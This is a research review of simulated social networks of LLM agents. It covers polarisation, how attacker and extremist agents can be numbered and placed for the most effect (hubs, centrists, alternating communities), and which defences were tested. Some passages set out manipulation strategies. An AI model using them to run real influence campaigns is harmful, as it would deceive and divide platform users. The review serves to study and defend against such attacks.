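Giving agents better information about real people may not stop them from polarising. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents to imitate real social media users and compared the agents' writing with the users' own. The agents amplified the users' most noticeable traits, which the researchers call generative exaggeration. According to Michailidis and colleagues, who discuss the study, extra political context made the agents more ideologically extreme, even though it came from users' own posts on X rather than from a survey.

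Right-leaning users were more likely to be exaggerated into caricatures. Nudo and colleagues also warn that making an agent more faithful to a user's politics can make its language more toxic. In a simulated attack, ordinary users might therefore post toxic comments because of how the model portrays a conservative or a liberal, whether or not anyone has provoked them.

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train and optimise the models, not to the design of the prompt. Their explanation is compatible with the persona study, even though changing the prompt had a dramatic effect there. If a model tends to exaggerate whatever political cue it receives, removing the cue will make it behave more moderately but leave the tendency in place, and the soccer result suggests that it will then exaggerate something else.

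### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a public social network where every user is an LLM agent. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English-language posts by 32,000 of its agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents had a backstory, the platform's term for a persona, but 4,805 had none, so the data can help test whether personas are necessary.

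Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an account that already posted about similar things as one that did not. Once connected, they grew more alike, and the similarity between neighbours increased sixfold over a year. This also happened among agents without backstories. Agents with backstories wrote posts that resembled those backstories less over time. Hashemi and Macy interpret these results as evidence of social influence.

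If that is right, agents can become more like their neighbours even without a persona. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because connected agents need to be compared with agents who were not connected. If everyone on the platform drifted towards the same few topics, neighbours would become more similar without influencing each other. Such a drift is quite possible, since conspiracy theories, cats and Yellowstone Park were among the most popular subjects.

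Similarity of topic is also quite different from political polarisation. The researchers identified 7,185 agents whose posts leaned liberal and 943 whose posts leaned conservative. That looks more like one camp dominating than a division into two, and it matches the leftward lean that Piao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. The conservative-leaning agents used more toxic language, which is consistent with the uneven exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues describe. The agents did disagree about humans, with some posting under #KillAllHumans and others under #SaveHumanity.

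About 31% of agents posted something toxic at least once, but they averaged more than 200 posts each. If all agents posted equally often and toxic posts were randomly distributed, a rate of less than two toxic posts in a thousand would be enough to produce that 31%. The researchers also had no control over the backstories, some of which may have described hostile characters, so Chirper.ai is not strictly a network without adversaries.

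### What each explanation accounts for

The experiments differ in what agents knew about themselves, whom they met and what was free to change.

| Simulation | Politics in the prompt | Whom agents met | What could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Political leaning and an initial belief | Random partners | Opinions | Convergence, mostly on the truth |
| Piao and colleagues | Current opinion only | Partners they chose to keep | Opinions and links | Two camps |
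| Piao and colleagues, random or fixed partners | Current opinion only | Random or original partners | Opinions | One camp with 75% of agents |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Full partisan persona | Followed accounts and popular strangers | Links | 8% of links between parties |
| Michailidis and colleagues, all deletions | Ideology and important issues | Followed accounts and political opponents | Links | Links between parties near real rates |

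The freedom to choose partners best explains why opinions split into two camps in one experiment and converged in others. But it only has this effect if agents tend to choose their own side, and the persona study suggests where that tendency comes from. Piao and colleagues gave their agents no backgrounds, although every prompt stated the agent's current opinion, such as support for the Republican Party. That statement closely resembles the sentence whose deletion did most to integrate the network of Michailidis and colleagues. The two explanations may therefore describe one process, in which a model is given a political label, tends to choose partners with the same label, and then receives mainly arguments that confirm it.

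Partisan labels are much less useful for explaining why neutral agents move away from the middle. The neutral agents in Piao and colleagues' study had no side to defend, so the questions they had to answer and the model's own leanings are more likely causes. The same applies to the drift that Lin and colleagues recorded among users given neutral personas and told to be passionate and expressive.

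Strongly partisan personas limit the effect that an attack experiment can detect. If virtually no links cross party lines without attackers, even a very effective campaign can't reduce them much further, so the comparison will show almost no added effect. The same campaign might cause a visible drop in a network where a fifth of links cross party lines. A model's tendency towards accurate or left-leaning views can also distort the results, by masking the effect of an attack that pushes the other way or making one that pushes in the same direction look more effective.

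Running the simulation without attackers measures the total drift but does not explain it. Chuang and colleagues used a simple control to isolate part of the drift, questioning the same agents without letting them interact. In a news-based simulation, each agent would receive the usual stories at every step but no posts or comments from other users. If extremity still rose just as fast, the news, the prompts or the model would be responsible, and the social network would contribute little.

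## How the number, placement and persistence of malicious agents matter

The attack on Lin and colleagues' network used almost one malicious comment for every two ordinary ones. Many attackers could not post on that scale, so it matters how much a few accounts can achieve. That depends on their number, their position in the network and whether they ever moderate their views. The measured effect also depends on whether researchers include the attackers' own opinions in the result, as several of these experiments do.

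### Hacked accounts in an equation

In 2021 Chen and Rácz, in *An Adversarial Model of Network Disruption*, studied an adversary that hacks k accounts in a Friedkin-Johnsen network. The adversary resets each account's innate opinion, the one its owner would hold without social influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. To avoid suspicion, a hacked account goes on responding to its friends. If all ties have full strength, a user with d friends settles at:

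expressed opinion = (innate opinion + sum of friends' expressed opinions) ÷ (1 + d)

Chen and Rácz proved that the adversary does best by choosing 0 or 1 rather than a value in between. They also proved that k hacked accounts can raise polarisation by at most 3k, where polarisation is the sum, not the average, of the users' squared distances from the average opinion.

The next table, from the preprint *Network disruption*, gives this total for two real networks. The adversary picks accounts one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most.

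| Accounts hacked | Twitter network (548 users) | Reddit network (556 users) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 2.34 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 3.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 6.70 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 15.05 | 1.09 |

Twenty malicious accounts, less than 4% of either network, multiply polarisation by eight on Twitter and by ten on Reddit. These ratios are large mainly because the users initially agreed so closely. Total polarisation for 548 users could reach 137, if half were at 0 and half at 1, so 2.34 is under 2% of the maximum. The standard deviation of Twitter opinions rose from about 0.02 to 0.07.

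Chen and Rácz report that the damage grows in proportion to the number of accounts in almost all settings. Reddit is an exception, since the first 20 accounts add 0.65 and the next 180 add only 0.37. They note that many Reddit users had a single friend, and that the total jumped whenever the adversary picked one of these users. This follows from the formula. If the friend is at 0.5 and the adversary resets the user's innate opinion to 0, the user settles at about 0.25. The squared distance from an average of 0.5 is then 0.0625, which nearly doubles the original total of 0.07 even if nobody else moves. The researchers removed three users with no friends, since hacking them would have raised polarisation without influencing anyone.

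### Two, four or six manipulators

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues ran a similar attack with language-model users. At each step, their program picks one user to post, and it is more likely to pick users with a high "activeness", a number from 0 to 1 that is low for most users and high for a few. Everyone that user can influence receives the post and reports a new opinion, while all other users keep theirs.

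To create an attack, the program turns two, four or six existing users into manipulators. It moves each manipulator's opinion to the nearer end of the scale, so that 0.2 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes −1, and raises their activeness and stubbornness. Manipulators get the same writing prompt as other users. Unlike the attackers in Lin and colleagues' experiment, they are not told to be abusive, so any effect comes from extreme opinions and frequent posting.

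The researchers used a Twitter network, a Reddit network and an artificial one. They averaged ten runs per setting and compared each attack with the same network without manipulators, which is the right baseline. Polarisation was consistently higher with manipulators, and it rose faster and further when there were more of them. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek all produced this pattern, although the size and speed of the rise varied.

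The size of the rise is harder to judge, because the paper plots its results as curves without giving figures. It also doesn't state the number of users. The Twitter and Reddit networks appear to be the ones Chen and Rácz attacked, in which case six manipulators would be about 1% of the users.

The prompt template may have weakened the half of the attack that opposed the topic, because it puts the word "Supporting" in front of every post a recipient reads. A complaint that remote work hurts collaboration would arrive as "Supporting Remote work hurts collaboration", which might confuse a small model. The baseline runs shared this flaw but had fewer strongly negative posts for it to distort.

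### When attackers count in the average

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues calculate polarisation over all users, including the manipulators. Take a network of 100 users whose opinions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.10. An attacker moves three typical users to 1 and three to −1. Before anyone has read a post, the variance is:

P = (94 × 0.10 + 6 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.154

Polarisation has risen by 54% without the manipulators influencing anyone. Two manipulators would give 0.118 and four would give 0.136, so measured polarisation would rise with the number of manipulators even if no ordinary user changed their mind. In a network of 550 users, the same six manipulators would add only about 10%.

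The distortion grows if ordinary users converge during the run. If their variance fell to the same 0.02 with and without the attack, the attacked network of 100 users would have a polarisation of 0.079, almost four times the baseline. With 550 users, the ratio would still be about 1.5.

The manipulators may still have influenced other users, but the published curves mix that influence with the effect of counting the manipulators themselves, in unknown proportions. Researchers could separate the two by leaving the same six users out of the calculation in both networks.

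### Attackers who never change their minds

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also compared persistent manipulators, whose opinions stay at 1 or −1, with susceptible ones, who start there but can be persuaded to moderate. Persistent manipulators caused much more polarisation. With susceptible ones, the network often drifted back towards the baseline.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect this. The average user in the Twitter network had about 13 friends. If all of them are at 0.6 and an adversary resets the user's innate opinion to 1, the user's expressed opinion becomes (1 + 13 × 0.6) ÷ 14, or 0.63. That is only 0.03 above the friends' opinions, so they would barely notice the change. A persistent agent in the same position would stay at 1, which is 0.4 above them.

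However, the experiment exaggerates the difference. A persistent manipulator adds its own extreme opinion to the average for the whole run, whereas a susceptible one adds less as it moderates. Persistent manipulators also post more often, because the program raises their activeness by 1 and that of susceptible ones by only 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. A user who starts at 0.1 therefore ends up at 0.6 if susceptible and 1 if persistent, and posts about two-thirds more often if persistent. A fair test would give both kinds the same activeness and vary only their stubbornness.

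### A graded response to more attackers

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, avoided the counting problem by measuring only the agents whose opinions could change. Their network had 50 agents, all running the small model Llama 3.2, and up to ten of them were biased. On a scale from −2 to 2, the biased agents stayed at 2 and the neutral agents started at −1, 0 or 1. In each of ten rounds, every neutral agent read the opinions and reasons of the other 49 and could then move by at most one point. The researchers ran each setting 15 times.

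The first row of the table gives the neutral agents' average shift with no biased agents present. The other rows give the effect of the biased agents, which is the average shift with them present minus the shift in the first row.

| Biased agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action | Friedkin-Johnsen equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (total shift) | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
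| 2 | +0.23 | +0.35 | +0.37 | −0.16 | +0.15 |
| 4 | +0.66 | +0.89 | +0.73 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| 6 | +1.18 | +0.94 | +1.10 | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| 8 | +1.44 | +1.06 | +1.01 | +0.85 | +0.48 |
| 10 | +1.47 | +1.23 | +1.13 | +1.15 | +0.52 |

Neutral agents moved a long way on three of the four topics even without biased agents. Berjawi and colleagues attribute the drift on vaccine mandates to a bias in the model. Six biased agents, 12% of the network, added 0.74 to 1.18 points to the drift on every topic. Two biased agents had a much smaller effect, and on climate the neutral agents moved less than they did with no biased agents. The paper's conclusion that even two biased agents cause measurable drift therefore holds for at most three topics.

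The drift also limits how much the larger attacks can add. Neutral agents start at an average of about 0 and cannot go beyond 2, so on a topic where they would drift to 0.78 anyway, attackers can add at most about 1.2 points. All the biased agents also argued for the side that Llama already leaned towards. Berjawi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with biased agents at −2, which would show how far a minority can push against that leaning.

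The comparison with the equation is less informative than it looks, because the equation gives half the weight to an agent's starting opinion in every round, while the prompt mentions only the agent's previous opinion. With no starting opinion to pull them back, the Llama agents unsurprisingly moved further. With equal weights, the equation should also level off at a shift of 0.34 with ten biased agents, not at the 0.47 that the paper reports.

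### One extremist or ten

Chen and colleagues, a different team from Chen and Rácz, found that the number of extremist agents had almost no effect. Their framework, EXAM, places extremists among 104 agents, each with about six neighbours. Each extremist's prompt contains fixed answers to a set of survey questions and an instruction to recruit others. After each round, each ordinary agent writes a diary entry that becomes part of its next prompt.

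In a scenario modelled on the subprime mortgage crisis, agents rated their willingness to withdraw deposits, sell assets and share rumours, and their belief in a coming collapse. The table shows how far, on average, their answers moved towards the extremists' answers on a seven-point scale.

| Extremists | All 104 agents | Ordinary agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.796 | 2.790 |
| 5 | 2.830 | 2.800 |
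| 10 | 2.825 | 2.761 |

These figures would fit a network in which one extremist is enough to start a panic. The extremist narrative passes from neighbour to neighbour, and every agent it reaches becomes a permanent source. Because each agent has six neighbours, a single source could reach most of the network within a few steps, and nine more sources would add little.

The results would fit equally well if the agents had panicked without any extremists. As in the election scenario, the final answers were compared with the initial survey, not with a run without extremists. Between the survey and the final answers, the agents took part in a scenario about mortgage defaults, hidden losses and tightening credit, and reflected on it in their diaries. If that alone raised their ratings by 2.8 points, one, five and ten extremists would each appear to have caused a 2.8-point rise.

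The scale's upper limit cannot fully explain why the three conditions produced such similar ratings. The ratings started at an average of 3.6 and could rise by at most 3.4 points, and they came fairly close to that limit. But they rose steadily over five rounds, and the conditions were already within 0.21 points of each other after the first, when there was more room to differ.

Other scenarios give better reasons to think that the extremists had some influence. During a simulated epidemic, willingness to be vaccinated fell by about three points from 5.3, as the extremists wanted. A description of an outbreak would be unlikely to have that effect by itself. In the election scenario, GPT-5.5 agents' support for electoral reform, which the extremists called a trap, fell from 4.8 to 2.6. Agents who have heard that banks are hiding losses, however, would be expected to panic even without extremists,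 and the banking scenario is the only one in which the researchers varied the number of extremists.

They did run one scenario with a proper control, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which neighbours chose whether to cooperate. With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 0.954 without extremists and 0.830 with extremists who always defected. Much of this fall can be explained without contagion. Five extremists make about 5% of all moves, and their opponents make another 5% in the same games. If those opponents always retaliated and everyone else played as before, cooperation would be about 0.86. Only the remaining 0.03 would have to come from ordinary agents defecting against each other.

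### Exposure and thresholds

The contrast between the two experiments is easier to understand in terms of exposure. In the network of Berjawi and colleagues, each extra biased agent added another extreme opinion to every neutral agent's prompt. In EXAM, each extra extremist was another starting point for a single narrative that could spread by itself. When Usman and Williamson held constant the number of hostile posts that each agent saw, four attackers did not reliably have more effect than one attacker.

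Their 448-trial experiment also included a condition with no attackers, in which agents saw one another's posts ranked by likes. These agents' final posts were slightly more alike than those of agents who saw only the topic, by about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. This was the only result that clearly held for both smaller and larger models. The difference cannot be attributed to the likes, because the comparison group saw no posts, but it is another change that researchers might attribute to an attacker if their study had no baseline.

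The response to more attackers may also have a threshold. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a population of ordinary and stubborn agents with an equation from the physics of magnets:

m = tanh[β(m_total + h)]

Here m is the balance of opinion among ordinary agents, from −1 to 1, and m_total is the balance with the stubborn agents included. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. While stubborn agents are few, the ordinary agents can hold a stable majority against them. Above a critical ratio, the whole population shifts to the stubborn agents' side.

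With a β of 1.5 and no leaning, the equation gives a critical ratio of about ten stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones. A leaning of just 0.05 in the stubborn agents' favour lowers it to about six. Attackers would appear nearly harmless in an experiment that tested only numbers below the threshold, and adding one more would appear to make no difference in an experiment that tested only numbers above it. Testing only above the threshold could explain EXAM's flat response, but only if a single extremist in 104 were already enough to cross it.

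### Hubs, communities and centrists

The best position for an attacker depends on the goal. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established convention. Each agent in a pair chose one of two words, aiming to match the other, and the committed agents always chose the less popular word. To simulate 10,000 agents with less computation, the researchers used response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models. They searched for the smallest committed group that succeeded in at least half of 200 runs.

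In a network with a few very well-connected users, the median threshold was 3% of the population when the committed agents occupied those hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. For comparison, Passaro and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% in an experiment with people, and thresholds from 2% to 67% in earlier work in which all the language-model agents could interact with one another.

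Placing attackers at hubs is therefore a very efficient way to win everyone over to one side. The result may not carry over fully to political opinions, because these agents scored points for matching their partners, whereas people get no such reward for agreeing about immigration. It also concerns persuasion towards unity, and opinion polarisation is zero if everybody ends up on the attacker's side.

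For an attacker who wants to divide a network, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found a better strategy than choosing hubs. They compared four ways of selecting manipulators: at random, by number of outgoing connections, by how often a user lies on the shortest path between others, and by community. The community strategy starts with an algorithm that finds tightly connected groups and gives each one a priority:

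priority = (1 − distance of the group's average opinion from 0) × number of members

A group of 100 users with an average opinion of 0.2 scores 80, and a group of 60 with an average of −0.1 scores 54. The program alternates between groups that lean towards one side and groups that lean towards the other. Within each group, it picks the best-connected user who shares the group's leaning. This strategy consistently raised polarisation the most.

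The researchers credit the result to spreading manipulators across communities, but alternating between sides may matter just as much. The other strategies ignore opinion, so they might place five of six manipulators at 1 and only one at −1, which would tend to pull the whole network in one direction. Testing a strategy that picks users at random but alternates between sides would show how much the communities themselves contribute.

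In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, hubs are poor targets for a different reason. Whichever account the adversary hacks, the changes in all users' expressed opinions add up to the change in that account's innate opinion. A hub spreads this fixed total thinly over many friends, which adds little to a measure based on squared distances. Chen and Rácz found that choosing the best-connected users was only slightly better than choosing at random in one type of artificial network. Choosing users with opinions close to the average worked much better, and an adversary can often guess who they are without knowing the network. In an artificial network with two opposed camps, random choices reduced polarisation.

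How useful a hub is to an attacker thus depends partly on its persistence. A hacked hub that persists in an extreme view broadcasts it to a large audience, but one that keeps averaging its friends' opinions will hardly look extreme.

Placement mattered less in EXAM, whose network had no real hubs. In the epidemic scenario, five extremists moved opinion by 3.11 to 3.16 points wherever they started, as long as every agent that received the narrative kept spreading it. When agents could stop spreading it, opinion moved by 3.66 points if the extremists started in the best-connected positions and 3.15 if they started in random ones. Comparing placements does not require a baseline run without extremists, so this finding is more secure than the total shift of about three points.

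### How the backbone model changes the outcome

In EXAM's election scenario, the choice of model mattered far more than the number or placement of extremists did elsewhere. By the end, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved only about a third as far as those running on the other three models. They had moved 2.5 points after one round, nearly as far as the others, but their net shift fell to 1.1 points in the second round and 0.9 by the fifth.

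The runs with the other three models were too short to show a similar reversal. Chen and colleagues stopped each run once the average answer changed by less than 0.15 points between rounds, which happened after two rounds for these models. With more rounds, their agents might have kept their answers or reconsidered them, as Claude's did. Running every model for a fixed number of rounds would be an easy way to find out.

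Some models also move towards a particular opinion regardless of what the attackers do. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), Llama agents shifted substantially towards a positive opinion even when only ten agents held it at the start and the majority was negative, provided that the two groups mixed freely. The model determined whether the shift happened, while group size and mixing affected how far the opinion spread.

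In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models revise a belief after reading another agent's view, then used the fitted rules to simulate 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the outcome, which depended instead on the wording of the messages and a small bias in each exchange. If every exchange raises the average belief by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 70 exchanges. Populations of four of the eight models became confident of false claims in this way.

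This does not contradict the finding about hubs, because overall connectivity and an attacker's position are different properties. But it is another reason to test attacks in both directions and compare each with a run without attackers.

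## Countermeasures tested in simulation

Researchers can tell whether a defence helped by comparing the defended network with one that was attacked but left undefended. They can also compare it with a network that was never attacked, which shows whether the defence repaired the damage, fell short, or changed users in ways unrelated to the attack. The simulated defences differ in when they act and what they change.

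| Defence | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late fact-checking | After a fixed delay | Removes or labels posts |
| Community notes | While a post circulates | Adds context written by users |
| Counter-amplification | During the discussion | Adds coordinated, moderate comments |
| Moderators | Throughout | Gives chosen users a neutral or opposing role |
| Filters and wider feeds | Throughout, attack or not | Decides which posts users see |
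| Hidden counts and biographies | Throughout, attack or not | Limits what users know about posts and authors |

### A late fact-checker and a team of four roles

Lin and colleagues tested two defences against the same attack. The first was an LLM fact-checker that examined posts three time steps after publication. It labelled each post true, false or unverified, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The platform removed posts labelled false with a confidence above 0.9 and showed the label beside the others.

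This defence was unlikely to work well. The attack window was three steps, so the attackers had mostly finished with an item by the time it was checked. The fact-checker also assessed only posts, while the attackers wrote in the comments below them. A version of a story rewritten to be more extreme could pass as true if it kept the original facts.

The second defence was counter-amplification by a team of agents. An analyst agent rates the extremism of a thread from 0 to 4 and estimates its sentiment, giving more weight to comments with more likes. If the thread looks risky, a strategist agent chooses a counter-argument and the size of the response. The suggested minimum in its prompt is 5 accounts for extremism level 1, 8 for level 2, 15 for level 3 and 30 for level 4, with 50% more if the thread is spreading fast. A leader agent retrieves arguments from a database of debate material and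 Wikipedia text, drafts several replies and posts the one it scores highest. Amplifier agents then support that reply with comments in the voices of ordinary users, experts and community figures.

After each round, the system calculates a reward:

reward = −(change in extremity) + (change in sentiment)

If extremity falls by 0.05 and sentiment rises by 0.03, the reward is 0.08. The system then adds 0.01 times the reward, here 0.0008, to the persuasiveness score of each argument it used. With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, thirty steps could hardly change which arguments score highest. The strategist also consults a log of past actions and is prompted to avoid what failed before. However, the log keeps only actions whose reward exceeded a positive threshold, so it contains no failures. Lin and colleagues call the system evolutionary, but they did not test a version without the learning.

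The next table compares all four conditions at step 30, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | No attackers | Attack, no defence | Attack, fact-checking | Attack, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 33.4 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Toxicity | 8.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Extremity | 44.7 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 31.1 |
| Comments with a logical fallacy | 36.1 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 21.7 |
| Comments with checkable evidence | 27.9 | 27.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |

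The team had the best score on every measure. By step 5, before the first factual clarification could have had any effect, extremity was already lower with the team (24.6) than with no defence (31.1).

### The team did more than undo the attack

The attackers had raised the extremity score by only 0.4 points, from 44.7 to 45.1. The team's defence lowered it to 31.1, which is 13.6 points below the level the network reached without an attack, so most of the 14.0-point reduction came from suppressing baseline drift.

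Fact-checking also left extremity 2.9 points lower than in the network without attackers. The attack did have a clear effect on sentiment, which fell by 8.3 points. Fact-checking recovered 3.9 of those points, while the team recovered all of them and added another 5.8.

These results are good evidence that the team can make this population write more moderately, but weak evidence that it can resist an adversary. Running the team in a network without attackers would distinguish the two effects. If extremity again finished near 31, the attack would have had almost no effect on the result.

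The suggestible ordinary users were also unusually receptive to this team. According to the researchers' summary, they prefer clarifications, short takeaways and advice on what to do next. Rocio, the nurse from Vermont, "tends to echo voices who balance empathy with pragmatism". The team wrote only about 9% of all comments, or one for every three malicious ones, and users who preferred outrage might have ignored the team.

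### The same quantities as target and test

The reward rises when extremity falls or sentiment improves, and Lin and colleagues then judged the team mainly on the same two things. The analyst weights comments by likes, while the final grader scores only ordinary users' comments and counts each one equally. But a team that learns to cheer people up will do well on both the reward and the final evaluation, whether or not anyone is better informed. A round can earn a positive reward even when extremity rises, for example if extremity goes up by 0.05 and sentiment by 0.10. Some anger is reasonable when accurate news is bad, as in the example of the hospital that postponed 40 operations, but the reward penalises it.

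The measures that were not part of the reward are more independent and give the team some support. The share of comments with checkable evidence was 4.3 points higher than in the undefended network, with standard deviations of 0.5 or less. But users who mirror others would cite more sources in a thread full of citations, so the increase may be a change of style.

The large difference in fallacies is less convincing, because the defended network already had the lowest rate at step 1 (10.2%, against 16.0% in the undefended network) and the category includes appeals to emotion, which overlap with what the reward discourages. On toxicity, the team beat fact-checking by 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation of the fact-checking score. Asking the users directly for their opinions, outside the discussion, would be a better test than any of these measures.

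### How much depends on the amplifiers

Lin and colleagues removed one role at a time and recorded the scores at step 30.

| Team | Extremity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31.1 ± 2.1 | 39.2 ± 2.0 |
| No analyst | 33.5 ± 2.9 | 33.9 ± 5.3 |
| No strategist | 41.0 ± 1.4 | 30.9 ± 1.2 |
| No leader | 41.9 ± 2.2 | 28.4 ± 2.0 |
| No amplifiers | 43.2 ± 4.6 | 26.9 ± 4.9 |

The paper concludes that counter-amplification has the largest effect. The results do not clearly support this, because removing the leader did nearly as much damage as removing counter-amplification, and the difference is well within the variation. A leader posting good arguments achieved very little on its own, finishing only 1.9 points below the undefended network. This weakens the paper's suggestion that leaders steer the discussion despite writing just over 1% of the comments.

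The reason the amplifiers matter is less clear. They write about six in seven of the team's comments, so removing them takes away both the appearance of agreement and most of the text. A test with a leader that posted as many comments under its own name would show whether ordinary users respond to the apparent agreement or to the amount of text.

### Moderators and rules for the whole network

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested defences against manipulators, who hold extreme opinions and post often. One defence turns some cooperative users into very active moderators. A neutral moderator keeps its opinion at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A contrarian moderator adds up its neighbours' opinions at every step and takes the extreme with the opposite sign. If the neighbours are at 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, the sum is 0.2, so the contrarian posts at −1.

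In highly polarised settings, contrarians generally reduced polarisation more than neutral moderators did when the network was under attack. Without an attack, they could increase it, because their rule is to answer even a faint leaning with the most extreme post available. A platform would have to know that it was under attack before using contrarians, and would need an up-to-date estimate of their neighbours' opinions.

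The other approach applies a rule to everybody. The researchers tried five:

- showing users neutral posts from outside the network;
- showing them random posts from earlier in the simulation;
- adding connections between users who had none;
- making each reader ignore, half of the time, a post by anyone whose opinion is beyond 0.5 in either direction;
- raising every user's activeness.

The filter affects honest users with strong opinions as well as manipulators. Raising activeness had a notable effect because it reduces the manipulators' share of posts. Suppose 94 ordinary users have an activeness of 0.1 and six manipulators have the maximum of 1. The program picks one user to post at each step, with probability proportional to activeness, so the manipulators write 6 ÷ 15.4, or 39%, of the posts. If everyone's activeness rises by 0.3, up to the maximum, the ordinary users reach 0.4 while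 the manipulators stay at 1, and the manipulators' share falls to 6 ÷ 43.6, or 14%. Because the number of posts per step is fixed, each extra post by an ordinary user replaces one that a manipulator might have written. On a real platform, more activity by ordinary users would not reduce the number of malicious posts.

All these defences reduced the effect of the attack, but polarisation generally stayed higher than in the network without manipulators. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because the calculation includes the manipulators' own opinions. If three persistent manipulators hold an opinion of 1 and three hold −1 in a network of 100 users, polarisation cannot fall below 0.06, even if everyone else is exactly neutral. If polarisation settles at 0.02 without an attack, no defence could return it to that level. In a network of 550 users, the minimum is only about 0.01.

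Moderators also distort the polarisation measure, because their own opinions count towards it. If typical opinions have a variance of 0.10, turning six of 100 users into neutral moderators lowers measured polarisation to 0.094 before anyone reads a post. Contrarians with extreme opinions raise it, as manipulators do.

### Fact-checking and labels without an attacker

Liu and colleagues compared four conditions on MOSAIC: no moderation, checks by an independent LLM, community notes written and rated by the agents, and a hybrid of the last two. About one post in ten was false, and no agent had a malicious goal. They concluded that all three kinds of moderation suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with true posts.

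Their main measure of success is the gap in engagement between true and false posts. This gap can widen even when false posts receive more attention than before. The next table therefore adds up the shares, likes and comments on false posts, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets. The GPT-4o figures for independent checks come from the version that reviewed five posts per step without web search.

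| Backbone model | No moderation | Independent checks | Community notes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 125 (1.3%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 374 (5.1%) | 35 (3.0%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 349 (2.5%) | 0 (0.0%) | 12 (0.1%) |

With independent checks, simulated users engaged far more with false posts on all three models, and false posts made up a larger share of engagement on two of them. Community notes reduced that share on all three. Some of the extra engagement may be harmless, because a comment that corrects a false post counts the same as one that endorses it.

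The fact-checks themselves probably did not cause most of the increase. In the Claude run with independent checks, the checker correctly identified no false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508. Verdicts of "true" might have encouraged agents to engage, or differences in prompt wording between conditions might have caused the rise.

Accuracy was also a problem. One GPT-4o version with web search caught every false post, but 78% of the posts it flagged were true. The hybrid did better. With Claude, it caught 81% of false posts without flagging any true ones.

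Other simulations produced conflicting results on labels. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, modelled the spread of three hateful posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and found that warning labels made them spread further. Targeting the users who amplified the posts worked better, cutting the spread on dense networks by 7.5 to 12.9%, with collateral damage of 5.7% to harmless content. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which public accuracy scores and blocking certain influencers both reduced misinformation, but encouraging comments did not.

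A label that warns of hate may work differently from one that scores accuracy. Huang's simulation also covers only part of the real spread. Even if every follower had reposted, the follower network would have accounted for only 8 to 24% of the posts' actual spread. Most reposts must therefore have come by other routes, and the simulated reductions do not apply to those.

### Debunking on a budget

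In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) set one LLM agent to spread misinformation and another to debunk it among 50 users with numerical opinions. At the start, 40% of the users sided with the debunker and 20% with its opponent. The debunker had a limited budget, and stronger messages used up more of it, so it had to decide when to use them.

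When the debunker sent its strongest messages in the first 20 rounds, its support peaked at 52%, compared with 50% under the ordinary strategy, a difference of one user in 50. Polarisation rose sharply during the burst and then eased, and the budget ran down so quickly that the researchers stopped these runs at 50 rounds instead of 100.

The rise in polarisation may be an artefact. The users follow a bounded-confidence rule, which should draw similar opinions together, but the formula in the paper pushes them apart:

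new opinion = opinion + μ × (opinion − neighbour's opinion)

With μ at 0.9, a user at 0.4 who hears from a neighbour at 0.2 moves away from the neighbour, to 0.58. Reversing the subtraction would move the user towards the neighbour, to 0.22. If the program contains the same error as the paper, the rule itself causes the polarisation. The strength of each message was also uncertain, because two LLM judges often disagreed about it, with agreement ranging from 0.09 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

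In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) replaced the formula with 30 LLM users who read and rewrote opinions in words. Two campaigns, one for a claim and one against it, could each deliver 250 messages early, late or evenly over 25 rounds. They compared every result with a run that had the same users and no campaigns.

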